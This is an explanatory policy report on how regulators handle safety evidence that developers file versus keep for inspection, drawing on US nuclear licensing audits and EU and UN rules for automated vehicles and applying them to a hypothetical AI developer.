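# Submitted and audit-only safety evidence in the regulation of AI developers

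## What regulators receive, and what stays with the developer

Companies that make reactors, cars, medicines or large AI models produce far more safety records than any regulator reads. They send some to their regulator and keep the rest. Submitted evidence is safety material that the developer must send to the regulator, which keeps it. Audit-only evidence (a descriptive term, not a statutory one) is safety material that stays with the developer and that the regulator may see on request or during an inspection. This distinction is decades old in nuclear power and medicine, but the rules for AI developers are new and much of the detail is still undecided.

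Calder, a hypothetical AI developer, is about to release a new model. It has a twelve-page summary of its safety tests and the raw logs behind that summary, which contain millions of prompts and answers, along with each answer's score. It also has a hazard analysis, which describes the ways the model could cause serious harm and the safeguard against each. Finally, it has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, which anyone with a copy could use to run the model.

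Calder will probably publish the summary on its website, perhaps with a few paragraphs cut, and send the uncut version to the regulator. The logs are likely to stay on Calder's servers until an official asks for the part that covers a particular test. The weights will almost never leave Calder, though an inspector might sit with its engineers while they run the model. The hazard analysis is harder to place because it is short enough to send and central to any safety decision, but it is also a guide to misusing the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, leaves the equivalent analysis with the manufacturer and opens it to inspectors. Another regulator could require developers to submit it at the outset.

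### Four positions for a piece of evidence

Anyone can read published evidence, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), which explains how the company's practices line up with California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, points out that public information seldom includes the exact conditions of a test and rarely lets readers tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result.

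Much published material has also been redacted, meaning that sensitive passages are removed from the released copy while the full text stays with those allowed to see it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this with its own documents. The NRC's *Regulatory Audits* (2019), the instruction its reactor staff follow when they examine a company's records, calls for a public and a non-public version of the audit report wherever sensitive information is involved. Readers can see where a paragraph has been blacked out and roughly how much is missing, but they can't tell what has been left out of a rewritten summary, or how much.

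Evidence is submitted when a rule requires the developer to send it without being asked. It is produced on request when the developer supplies it because the regulator asked. Inspected evidence stays with the developer, and officials read it on the premises or through an online portal without taking a copy. NRC staff, for example, may read a company's files through a portal, but the agency tells the company to block downloading and copying so that the files do not become agency records.

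Whether evidence counts as submitted depends on who holds a copy. If Calder sends the regulator a week of test logs and the regulator keeps them, those logs become submitted evidence, whatever Calder intended. NRC staff who want to take a document away need the company's permission, and the company first gets a chance to mark what it regards as confidential. Staff may not borrow a file for a few days and give it back. When someone makes a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law on public access to government records, the agency must consider every document in its employees' possession, including documents that never entered the docket, the official file on an application.

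The US Department of Justice described the US Supreme Court's *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) as the leading case on this boundary. A group of doctors wanted the raw data behind a federally funded study of diabetes treatments, which had linked the drug tolbutamide to deaths from heart disease. The researchers had kept the data throughout, though the government had paid about $15 million for the study, had a right to look at the data and could have taken permanent custody of them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had also used the published results to propose new warning labels. The Court nevertheless ruled against the doctors, holding that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers only records an agency has created or obtained, not those it could have obtained. The FDA had copied a small sample of the data during an audit, and it had to hand over that sample when a judge in a separate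 proceeding ordered it to produce all the study data it possessed.

*Forsham* concerned research grantees, and other disclosure laws have their own tests, so the case does not settle the matter for every AI regulator. It does explain some otherwise puzzling practices, such as officials travelling to read a file that the company could have emailed.

### Reasons for leaving evidence with the developer, and for filing it

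The most familiar reason for keeping material back is to protect trade secrets. The concern is serious largely because public-records law lets a competitor request Calder's logs once an agency holds them. Exemptions exist for confidential business information, but Calder then depends on an official to apply them correctly.

Brundage and colleagues note that AI companies already withhold parts of their work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats because criminals or hostile states could use them. This is a good reason not to publish the material but a weaker reason not to file it with a regulator, which can keep it confidential. How much weaker depends on how well the regulator secures its servers.

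Those servers are not always safe. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) told BioNTech that attackers had accessed documents from the application for its COVID-19 vaccine with Pfizer. According to BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020), the documents were on an agency server and the attack had not breached either company's systems. EMA later confirmed that some of the accessed documents on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines had leaked onto the internet. Anyone who copied Calder's weights from a regulator's server would have the product itself.

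The volume of records is also a problem. The diabetes study in *Forsham* followed just over 1,000 patients and generated more than 55 million records. An agency that received all of them would have had to store and index them before reading any. Staff are scarce too, which is part of Brundage and colleagues' argument for private auditors. They do not want to rely entirely on governments to have the expertise and agility that the work needs.

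Each of these reasons applies to some files more than others. The risk of theft is a strong reason to keep the weights in one place, but a poor reason to withhold a twelve-page summary. Calder can reasonably decline to send the logs because of their volume, but that doesn't justify withholding the hazard analysis.

The main reason for filing is that the regulator's copy stays unchanged. If Calder rewrites its hazard analysis after an accident, the filed version still shows what Calder claimed on the day of release. After the EMA theft, *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021) reported the agency's finding that someone had intentionally manipulated the leaked documents. The agency could say this because it held the originals.

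A filed record also remains available after the officials who first read it have left. An official deciding whether to withdraw an approval, or a court reviewing that decision, can consult the file but not an earlier official's memory of what they saw at the company's offices. US nuclear licensing goes furthest in requiring such a record. Under its reliance rule, the company must formally submit whatever the regulator relies on for its safety decision.

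The diabetes study shows what an agency risks when it lacks the underlying data. When the FDA moved to withdraw phenformin, another of the drugs in the study, the administrative law judge concluded that the missing data cast considerable doubt on the study's reliability. The Commissioner of Food and Drugs agreed and based the withdrawal largely on other evidence. He also decided that the agency did not have to submit the raw data, because it had relied on the study rather than on the data themselves. An agency can therefore sometimes avoid filing the data by relying on a report of them, but it must then defend the study with the report alone.

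### Safety cases, product reviews and process audits

A regulator that cannot take in every record can ask for a safety case, which organises the evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes a definition with a larger role for the regulator, which sets a limit on risk. The developer then identifies hazards, models how harm could come about and evaluates its safeguards to show that the risk stays below that limit.

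Calder's safety case might claim that the model cannot help a novice attack a power grid. It would list the skills such an attack requires and cite tests in which the model lacked them. Calder could file this in a few dozen pages and keep the logs, and the regulator would at least know which logs matter.

Feakins and colleagues think that work on safety cases for frontier AI could become what safety engineers call paper safety, a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. In older industries, engineers build the safety case from the start of design and maintain it until the system is retired. The frontier AI literature has concentrated on the moment of deployment, and tends to treat a model as safe because testers could find nothing wrong with it. They object that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that a record of test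 flights without a crash would not be enough. They also found a published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. If Calder writes its safety case only at release, the regulator will learn about the final tests and rather little about earlier design choices.

The European Commission's vehicle regulation provides for reviews of both the product and the organisation that makes it. In the product review, the authority spot-checks the manufacturer's records to see whether its safety argument is logical and whether the vehicle's functions match it. Testers also try the vehicle on a track and feed its components signals that mimic an internal failure. In the process audit, the authority checks whether the manufacturer's safety management system has working procedures for design, testing, failure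 tracking and release, and whether staff follow them. A manufacturer that passes gets a certificate valid for up to three years.

For Calder, a product review would mean rerunning some of the tests on the new model. A process audit would mean finding out who can delay a release and whether bad test results reach that person. Each can miss problems the other would catch, because a well-run company can still ship a dangerous model, and a company with a harmless product on sale may be using a riskier model internally, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at whole companies. A process audit also relies more on governance records and staff interviews, and much of that material is hard to put in a filing.

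### Timing, completeness and verifiability

When some evidence stays with the developer, regulators and developers can disagree about when regulators see it, whether regulators know about all of it, and whether it is trustworthy.

Timing matters because evidence that reaches the regulator before release can change the release. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then dealt with them. Logs that Calder hands over after an accident may explain it, but by then the model is in use. Even if a regulator saw everything before launch, its evidence may be out of date by the next update, because a developer can change software every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days.

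Completeness requires the regulator to know what evidence exists, but not to hold or read all of it. Suppose Calder ran forty tests and its summary covers thirty-one. An official who can demand any record can demand the records of the other nine only if she knows they took place. A right of access is therefore of little use without a list of what exists. NRC auditors list the documents they examined, in enough detail for someone to find them again through the company's filing system. That list is useful to a successor, but it cannot include a document that nobody mentioned to the auditors.

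A record is verifiable if someone can show that it is genuine and correct. A log is genuine if the test produced it and nobody has changed it since. A hash commitment, a short digital fingerprint that the developer files at the time of the test, can help to establish this. But a genuine log of a badly designed test still gives a wrong picture of the model, and someone has to repeat the test or study how it worked to discover the flaw. Filing a record does not establish whether it is genuine or correct, because a company can file a false record as easily as keep one.

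Audits differ in how much outsiders must take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this explicit. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them, and at the highest they could rule out any deception that mattered. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice in AI at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. On that assessment, nobody auditing Calder today could rule out that the company had deceived them.

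## Nuclear licensing in the United States: what the regulator relies on must be filed

US nuclear licensing is a useful comparison for AI regulation because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an unusually explicit rule about which evidence a company must file.

A company that wants to build a reactor, change an operating one or use a new method of safety analysis applies to the NRC, whose staff write a safety evaluation to support the decision. Federal regulations require the company to send in the application and to keep, but not send, a much larger body of records, such as detailed calculations and procedures. However, under the reliance rule in LIC-111, the NRC's office instruction on regulatory audits, any information that staff rely on for a regulatory finding, including information from these records, "must be submitted on the docket". The company submits it by formally sending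 it to the agency's document control desk.

The rule is older than the current instruction: the NRC's first version of LIC-111, from 2008, already contained it.

An audit can inform the staff but cannot by itself support a safety finding. LIC-111 states this and tells staff to keep final licensing conclusions out of their audit reports. An engineer who reads a calculation on the company's premises and finds it convincing can't cite it as a reason for approval until the company files it.

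### How a regulatory audit works

An audit usually takes place in the middle of a larger review, once staff have read the application and have questions about it. The team leader writes a plan and should send it to the company at least 14 days before the audit. The plan names the team, gives the subject and schedule, and lists the documents that staff want to see. A simple plan is a page or two long, and a complex one is eight to ten pages or more. The NRC publishes the plan after removing sensitive passages.

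The NRC's 2026 *Audit Plan for the Regulatory Audit of the Topical Report WCAP-19042-P/NP* shows how specific the staff's questions can be. Westinghouse, a reactor designer and fuel supplier, wants approval for electronic instruments that monitor neutrons in a reactor. Its filing mentioned reports concluding that the equipment met an industry standard for safety computers, but gave no supporting information. The staff asked for a summary of the analysis and asked to read the outside verification team's reports. They also wanted the equipment test records, including any failures.

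During the audit, staff mostly read documents that are not on the docket. They may check only a sample, much as European vehicle authorities spot-check a manufacturer's files, and they interview the company's engineers about how they used the material. Audits can last from a few days to months. NRC project manager Klett (2021) planned a remote audit of about six months, with a team of 21 people, for the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania (*Susquehanna Steam Electric Station, Units 1 and 2*). The staff began with a list of 20 items and expected to add to it as they read. An audit team that finds what may be an immediate safety problem must tell NRC management at once.

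During an audit, the staff read the company's documents and identify what it must file. Asking to see a document does not count as asking for it to be filed, so the staff follow up with a formal request for additional information. Once the company's answer is on the docket, the staff can rely on it. The company can also file the material by formal letter without waiting for a request.

The team then has 90 days to write an audit report, or less if the licensing decision comes sooner. The report lists the participants and the documents they examined, describes the discussions and explains how the staff will resolve any open questions. The company may check a draft for factual errors and confidential material. The report records facts and observations so that the final safety evaluation can refer to it.

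### Supporting materials and working files

An audit also produces paperwork inside the NRC, and LIC-111 distinguishes two kinds. One kind is supporting materials, the documents needed to substantiate the decision or show how the agency reached it. They belong to the official record whether the company supplied them or NRC staff wrote them, and the company must formally submit the ones it supplied.

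Working files are the staff's own notes, rough calculations and drafts. Staff can usually destroy them after incorporating them into a final product. They must keep a working file if they circulated it to colleagues for an official purpose and it contains unique information that helps explain the agency's decision.

Whether a document is a working file or supporting material depends on how staff use it. A reviewer might run a rough calculation to check one of the company's figures and treat it as a working file. If staff later rely on that calculation to justify a finding in the safety evaluation, it is supporting material. LIC-111 therefore warns staff to take particular care with notebooks and calculations. If someone has requested a hearing or might request one, staff should keep all their communications with the company.

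### An audit of Westinghouse's accident analysis

In February 2025 Westinghouse asked the NRC to approve an extension of its method for analysing loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water. It submitted the request as a topical report, which describes a method or product so that individual plants can cite it once the NRC has approved it. The extension covers reactors with two cooling loops, where some of the emergency water enters above the core. Much of the review concerned how that water flows down through the fuel and how hot the metal tubes around the fuel get.

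NRC staff audited the work over three days in February 2026. According to the agency's *Regulatory Audit Report for Topical Report WCAP-16996-P/NP-A, Revision 1, Supplement 1*, they examined calculation notes and other documents and discussed 38 topics with Westinghouse's engineers. They decided that 13 topics needed a formal request for additional information, four might need one, and the other 21 did not.

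Several of the 13 requests were for information Westinghouse had just provided. The staff had asked which sizes of pipe break would make the water injected above the core matter most. Westinghouse described the pressure at which injection starts and compared it with the pressure expected after breaks of various sizes. It also produced diagrams showing where the water enters. In both cases the staff concluded that they needed a formal request to document the information.

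Other requests called for more work. Westinghouse would have to both document and justify how it modelled water flowing down through the plate above the hottest fuel. On the last topic, the company acknowledged that it might need to review more data to give a rigorous answer.

Many of the 21 topics that led to no request were simple clarifications, such as the meaning of a term or of the data in a figure. Other topics settled without a request are closer to the boundary between clarification and evidence that must be filed. The NRC's *Regulatory Audit Report for Westinghouse Electric Company Topical Report WCAP-18965-P/NP* describes an audit two months later in which staff asked about sensitivity studies in a filing on reactor-core software. Westinghouse supplied the supporting documentation, and after reviewing it the staff saw no need for a formal request, though they did need one for the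 missing headings of two tables.

This is consistent with the reliance rule if the staff relied on the filed description and used the other documents only to check it. But the reviewer decides for herself whether a document helped persuade her or only confirmed what she had already read. The decision would be easier for an official who read the logs of Calder's nine unreported tests. Those logs have no filed statement to confirm, so if they helped convince her that the model was safe, Calder would have to file them or an account of them.

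### The Inspector General's findings on formal requests

The reliance rule works only if staff ask for the information they need. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Use of Requests for Additional Information* (2021) examined how staff request information when licensing storage for spent nuclear fuel. It did not cover reactor licensing, so its findings are indirect evidence about audits like those at Westinghouse.

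Each request should contain a question, an explanation of why the company's existing information is deficient, and the regulation the company must meet. A senior reviewer and several managers check the request before it goes out, and the division's management must approve a second round of questions.

The Inspector General found the process effective and efficient overall, but staff disagreed about what they should ask. The NRC wanted staff to be "risk-informed", which meant concentrating on the matters most significant for safety. The auditors asked 25 project managers and technical reviewers whether to send a request about something that the regulations required but that had little effect on safety. Sixty percent said yes, 24 percent said no and 16 percent were unsure.

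Some project managers thought reviewers asked questions out of curiosity, while some reviewers felt they were not allowed to ask questions. Other reviewers had used their engineering judgement to narrow a review, and said they were less likely to do so again after the agency's lawyers questioned it. A dispute that reached division management could hold up a case for weeks, although the auditors found no major schedule delays.

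Turnover among managers added to the problem. In roughly the first year after the NRC formed the division in October 2019, 15 people served as branch chiefs, and new chiefs often lacked experience in the discipline they oversaw. They could take longer to approve a reviewer's request because they did not understand the reason for it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended staff training, clearer guidance on risk and a formal handover process for managers. Even with an explicit rule, what gets filed on the docket depends partly on how the office is managed.

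### Cost, delay and public access

Formal requests take time on both sides. Staff have to draft them and get them approved, the company has to prepare an answer it can defend, and the decision may have to wait. Concern about this is long-standing, and the NRC's *Internal Audit of Request for Additional Information Process* (2017) cited significant interest inside and outside the agency in making the process efficient. In the Westinghouse accident review, the staff began their audit after almost a year and finished it with at least 13 formal requests to make.

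The NRC responds that audits reduce the burden. One stated aim of the neutron-instrument audit is to minimise formal requests, since staff can clear up misunderstandings in conversation and write better questions about whatever remains. Representatives of the spent-fuel industry told the Inspector General that the request process was "helpful" and "not overly burdensome". This is fairly good evidence that companies can tolerate a filing rule, though none of it measures how much time an audit saves.

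Audit reports can also be late. The report on the February audit is dated 7 July 2026 in its catalogue entry (NRC, 2026), 144 days after the audit ended, and the agency released it on 15 July.

Audits also give the public less information. If the staff had put all 38 questions to Westinghouse in formal letters, the questions and answers would have gone on the docket. Instead, 21 of the topics appear only as short paragraphs in the audit report, some with their technical content redacted. The NRC generally does not announce an audit's opening and closing briefings or hold them in public, and no one can use FOIA to obtain files that staff only viewed on a company's portal.

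The list of examined documents is blank in the public versions of both the February and April reports, although numbering in the April list shows that it had ten entries. Companies help decide what is removed from public versions. The public version of another Westinghouse audit report followed the company's own markup of proprietary material, according to the cover letter by Lenning (2026), in *Audit Report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Regulatory Audit*.

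The NRC has made audits more visible over time. In 2008 staff had to share the audit plan with the company and could write up the results as an internal memorandum. The 2019 revision requires a public plan and a detailed report. Whatever happens in the audit, the documents behind the decision must still be filed on the docket. Filing a document does not necessarily make it public, because the company can mark it as proprietary. Westinghouse submits its topical reports in proprietary and non-proprietary versions for this reason.

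The second reply is stronger, but it depends on staff having correctly judged which documents they relied on. An outsider who cannot see even the titles of the other documents has little chance of checking that judgment.

### Revision and reform since 2019

The NRC appears to have reissued LIC-111 since the 2019 revision. Its report on the April 2026 audit cites the instruction under a new document number, whose digits suggest a date in early November 2024. The 2026 plan for the neutron instruments still states the reliance rule in the same words as the 2021 Susquehanna plan, and it still bans copying from the portal.

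In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to review and overhaul its rules. NRC officials said in March 2026 that they were on target to meet the 23 November deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a Washington research group, says the overhaul is meant to make the agency's work faster, more efficient and more consistent.

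Some of the new rules affect who can test the evidence in the record. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) took effect on 15 May and loosens the procedure for hearings that the agency must hold even if nobody objects to a licence. A separate proposal would streamline contested hearings, in which opponents can challenge an application. The final rule is planned for 20 October 2026, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

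The proposal most relevant to filing concerns reactors that the Departments of Energy or War have already tested. The NRC wants its reviews to build on that work instead of repeating it. If the reliance rule applies unchanged, anything the staff rely on from those tests will still have to be filed on the docket. The filing could contain the full test data or only a report of them, as with the FDA and the diabetes study.

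## Automated vehicles in Europe: a filed package and analyses kept for inspection

European vehicle law lets an authority approve a driverless vehicle based partly on an analysis that its assessors have read but the authority does not hold. Under the NRC's reliance rule, the company would have to file that analysis before the regulator could rely on it.

A national authority must grant type approval to a vehicle design before vehicles of that design may go on sale. An organisation called a technical service often does much of the testing and assessment on the authority's behalf. The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers the automated driving system, which is the hardware and software that drive the vehicle. It applies to vehicles that carry people or goods within a fixed area, vehicles that run between two hubs on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves.

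The regulation contains performance requirements and tests, but the Commission considered automated driving too complex to rely on these alone. The manufacturer must therefore also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk, meaning it is no more dangerous overall than a human-driven vehicle doing a comparable job.

### The three-part documentation rule

Point 3.1.1 in Part 2 of the regulation's Annex III divides the documentation into an information document, a formal documentation package, and confidential material that the manufacturer keeps.

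The manufacturer submits the information document to the authority with its application, and the document becomes part of the approval. It contains brief entries under a long list of headings, including the conditions in which the vehicle can drive, its sensors and its response to failures. The manufacturer also reports which scenarios it selected for its own tests, the results, how uncertain they are and how it interprets them. It then declares that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

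The formal documentation package explains how the system works, and the authority uses it as the basic reference for its tests. The manufacturer lists every variable the system senses, with its working range and its effect on the vehicle's behaviour, and labels each component so that an inspector can match the hardware and software to the right document. The package explains the design features, such as a backup system, that keep the vehicle safe when something fails.

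Point 3.5.5 defines the retained material, which the regulation describes as confidential and as intellectual property. The main part is an analysis of how the system will avoid or reduce hazards. The manufacturer first considers the hazards of the general concept, then analyses the actual system both from possible hazards to the design and from the design to possible hazards. It may use a fault tree, which traces an unwanted event such as a collision back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. It may also use a failure mode and effects analysis, which examines what happens if a single component fails. The retained material also includes the plans and results of the manufacturer's validation tests.

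The analysis must cover at least eight subjects, including component failures, misreadings of the surroundings, foreseeable misuse, cyber-attacks and loss of connection to a remote operator. An inspector who finds nothing on misuse therefore knows that something is missing. But point 3.1.1 does not require an index of the retained files, so she cannot check what the company shows her against a list of the individual studies.

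The authority must keep the formal package for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type permanently ends, and the manufacturer must keep the retained material available for ten years from the same date. If a model stays in production for eight years, its hazard analysis should still exist 18 years after the first vehicle left the factory.

The division between filed and retained material is not entirely clear. The manufacturer gives the authority a description of the test results but keeps the results themselves. When the authority later runs its own tests on failures, the outcome must correspond to the "documented summary of the hazard analysis". The regulation does not specify whether that summary belongs in the filed package.

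### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose a company has built a driverless shuttle for city streets, with a top speed of 40 km/h, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The regulation requires the shuttle to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. If the pedestrian had been in plain view and crossing at walking pace, the shuttle would have to avoid a collision.

Whether the shuttle can do this depends largely on how fast it passes the van. The regulation's formula for road users who cut in front of a vehicle assumes that the system takes 0.1 seconds to begin braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach a full deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. If half of the 0.3 seconds counts as lost time, a shuttle travelling at v metres per second needs roughly 0.25v + v²/12 metres to stop.

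If the pedestrian appears 8 metres ahead, a shuttle travelling at 40 km/h cannot stop, because it needs about 13 metres. It hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h, only 12 km/h slower, and so fails the requirement. At 30 km/h it stops just in time. The main safeguard is therefore to slow down before anyone appears, and the regulation requires the system to anticipate hidden pedestrians.

In the information document, the company would state that the shuttle runs on city streets at up to 40 km/h, name the hidden pedestrian as one of its critical scenarios, and briefly summarise the results. In the formal package, the company would explain that the shuttle slows to, say, 25 km/h beside parked vehicles, and describe how its sensors recognise them. It would also document its method for generating scenarios beyond those listed in the regulation.

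The retained analysis would contain the reasons for choosing 25 km/h. Its fault tree might show that the shuttle fails to slow down when it mistakes a parked van for one waiting in traffic, and the validation results would show how often that happened. Suppose the shuttle failed to slow in 12 of 4,000 simulated runs, nearly all of them with the sun low in the sky. The filed summary could truthfully state that the shuttle had met the company's target, but an official who read only the summary would not learn that most of the failures happened in low sun.

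The company also has considerable freedom in setting that target. A footnote to the regulation suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval*, their guidance for the Commission's research centre, that this figure is only an example. A manufacturer may choose another measure if it can show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable service, such as a bus for a shuttle or a taxi for a robotaxi. Where good accident data do not exist, it may propose a target based on expert judgement. To judge whether a target is demanding enough, an assessor has to examine the reasoning behind it.

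The requirements are stricter for cars that park themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amends the 2022 regulation, limits such a car to 30 km/h while parking and requires it to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. The tests include moving objects that are hidden from the car at first.

### Spot checks and witnessed tests

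An assessor connects the filed documents to the retained ones by spot-checking the analysis. For the shuttle, she might ask for the entry on blocked views, follow it to the rule that slows the vehicle beside parked vans, and then ask for the test results. She must also check that the validation plans were robust enough to demonstrate safety and that the company completed them.

A spot check can easily miss an isolated error. If the company analysed 200 hazards and got one badly wrong, a random check of 20 would have a one in ten chance of including it. But the regulation calls for "targeted" checks, and a good assessor can improve the odds by choosing hazards that are severe or that the company's analysis covers with weak arguments. The regulation therefore requires assessors to be competent in two international standards for vehicle safety, one on malfunctions and the other on systems that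 work as designed but still behave dangerously, for example because a sensor cannot detect objects well in fog.

The authority uses the documents to choose tests, which it runs itself or has the technical service perform or witness. It must run or witness a minimum set of track and road tests before approval, and it cannot approve a vehicle on computer simulations alone. In one test, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h. The authority sets details such as the vehicle's speed and the dummy's position, and it can add scenarios. For the shuttle, it could move the dummy closer to the van's front bumper or repeat the test at sunset.

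These tests give the authority evidence that does not depend on the manufacturer's records, but they cannot show that an event such as a fatal crash is rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle causes fewer than one death per ten million hours, testers would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. Any claim of such a low rate therefore rests on the manufacturer's simulations, road data and assumptions, which are mostly in the retained material.

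After the checks, the technical service reports to the authority. The regulation's model report has headings for the review of the manufacturer's safety analysis, the reasons for choosing each test scenario and the results of each test. It ends with a "final judgement" on the safety assessment, so the retained analysis directly informs the decision. An NRC audit report, by contrast, must leave such conclusions out. The authority publishes the result as an annex to the approval certificate, based on the manufacturer's documents, the technical service's report and the tests.

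How well the assessor's report substitutes for filing the analyses depends on how much detail she includes. A later official can question her reasoning if she records that the shuttle did not respond to parked vans in low sun and explains why she accepted the risk. But if she writes only that the analysis was satisfactory, the official has to start again with the manufacturer's files. The model report prescribes headings but not how much detail to put under them.

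The technical service must at least record which versions of the documents it inspected, so a successor can ask for the same ones. But the company could change an unfavorable table without changing the version number, and only a copy or a hash commitment made at the time of the inspection would reveal the change.

### Inspection after approval

The regulation is less clear about how long the authority may keep inspecting the retained material. Under point 3.1.1(c), the manufacturer must open it for inspection "at the time of the ADS type-approval", but the wording in point 3.5.5.1, on the manufacturer's "analytical approach(es)", is "at the time of the type-approval and afterwards".

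A company could argue that an analytical approach is a method, and that only the method stays open to inspectors after approval. On that reading, if the shuttle hit a pedestrian two years later, the company would show inspectors how it builds fault trees but could refuse to show them the 4,000 simulated runs. It could also argue that point 3.1.1(c) is the more specific rule for confidential material.

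The broader reading, under which everything in point 3.5.5 stays open to inspection, fits the rest of the text better. The regulation's next paragraph includes the validation plans and results among the things the authority inspects when it assesses the analytical approach. The duty to keep the material for ten years after production ends would also serve little purpose if the authority's right to see it ended with the approval. This second argument isn't conclusive, since a court or an accident investigator might have other powers to demand the records.

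The Commission's later documents do not settle the question. Ciuffo and colleagues comment on the regulation paragraph by paragraph, but state that they offer no guidance on the documentation rules. The Commission's 2026 amendment, in force since 24 March, changes only a diagram and a paragraph about partner organisations in Annex III, so both phrases are unchanged.

This small drafting problem would matter a great deal in any law modelled on the rule. If an AI law copied only the wording of point 3.1.1(c), an official investigating Calder's model a month after release would have no clear right to see the test logs.

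### Safety management certificates and reports from the road

The rules on the manufacturer's safety management system give the authority a firmer right to return. A manufacturer needs a certificate for this system before it can get a type approval. To apply for the certificate, it submits documents describing the system and a signed declaration of compliance, and the authority then carries out the process audit.

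After issuing the certificate, the authority may check "at any time" that the manufacturer still meets the requirements. It must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the manufacturer does not immediately correct, and the vehicle can then lose its approval. The manufacturer must also tell the authority about relevant changes to the system and show that independent internal audits take place regularly, for example every two years.

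This lets inspectors avoid some of the uncertainty over timing. The procedures they audit include failure tracking, which is hard to check without looking at some failures. An inspector could therefore ask who reviewed the low-sun failures and what the reviewers decided, even if the company disputes her right to reopen the whole analysis.

Other companies may hold some of the evidence. The shuttle's manufacturer might buy its pedestrian-detection software from a supplier and pay another firm to run the fleet. The 2022 regulation required the manufacturer to have suitable arrangements with suppliers so that their safety procedures met most of the same standards as its own. The 2026 amendment extends this to any organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the system, including service providers. The manufacturer can meet the requirement through contracts, but the provision does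 not itself give the authority a right to inspect those organisations' files.

Ciuffo and colleagues describe the new evidence that a manufacturer must submit after its vehicles go into service. The manufacturer must report a collision without delay if someone needs medical help, an airbag inflates or the damage exceeds a threshold. It has one month to report other safety problems that it needs to fix. Every year it must also send the authority a report showing, among other things, that the vehicle's record on the road is consistent with the safety performance the authority assessed before approval.

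The annual report is a useful test of the retained analysis. If the shuttle brakes hard beside parked vans far more often than the simulations predicted, something in the analysis was probably wrong. The vehicle records each emergency manoeuvre and detected collision, with the time, the place and the software version, and must be designed to protect those records from tampering.

The manufacturer writes the report, but authorities can ask for the data behind it. The manufacturer must send these data in an agreed file format, so the authority gets a copy, unlike when it inspects the hazard analysis. The manufacturer is also supposed to disclose any pre-processing of the data.

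### Draft UN Regulation No. 185

Many countries outside the European Union also use type approval, under vehicle regulations that governments negotiate at a United Nations forum in Geneva. At its session of 22–26 June 2026, the forum adopted the text of UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, so its scope is much wider than that of the EU regulation, which is limited to three uses.

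The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends, around the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. A country that objects, or gives notice that it does not intend to apply the regulation from that date, will not be bound by it.

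The draft depends on written safety arguments even more than the EU regulation does. In March, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the draft relies more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (meeting reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

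He said the same was true of a companion text, a global technical regulation that the United States helped to negotiate. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by lawyers at Sidley, notes that the companion text relies on a safety case instead of setting a single performance measure that every vehicle must meet. The US vehicle-safety agency, NHTSA, has sought public comment on the text in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

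A safety case is flexible, which suits a technology that differs so much between manufacturers. A fixed test of a shuttle and a dummy may reveal very little about a lorry on a motorway. But with a safety case, it matters more who holds the evidence. Anyone with a track can repeat a pass/fail test by putting a dummy behind a van and measuring the speed of impact. If a manufacturer claims that its vehicle handles blocked views at least as well as a careful driver, a reader needs the supporting data to judge the claim. Under a division like the EU's, an authority could hold the claim and the reasoning while the data stayed with the manufacturer.

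Late in the drafting, governments were still working on how to assess safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a Canadian proposal of December 2025 to align the two texts' provisions on this subject. Experts are also preparing a guidance document. The draft of 15 May 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, covers the structure of a safety case, the tests authorities use to confirm it and the thresholds for reporting events on the road. It gives explanations and examples but adds no obligations.

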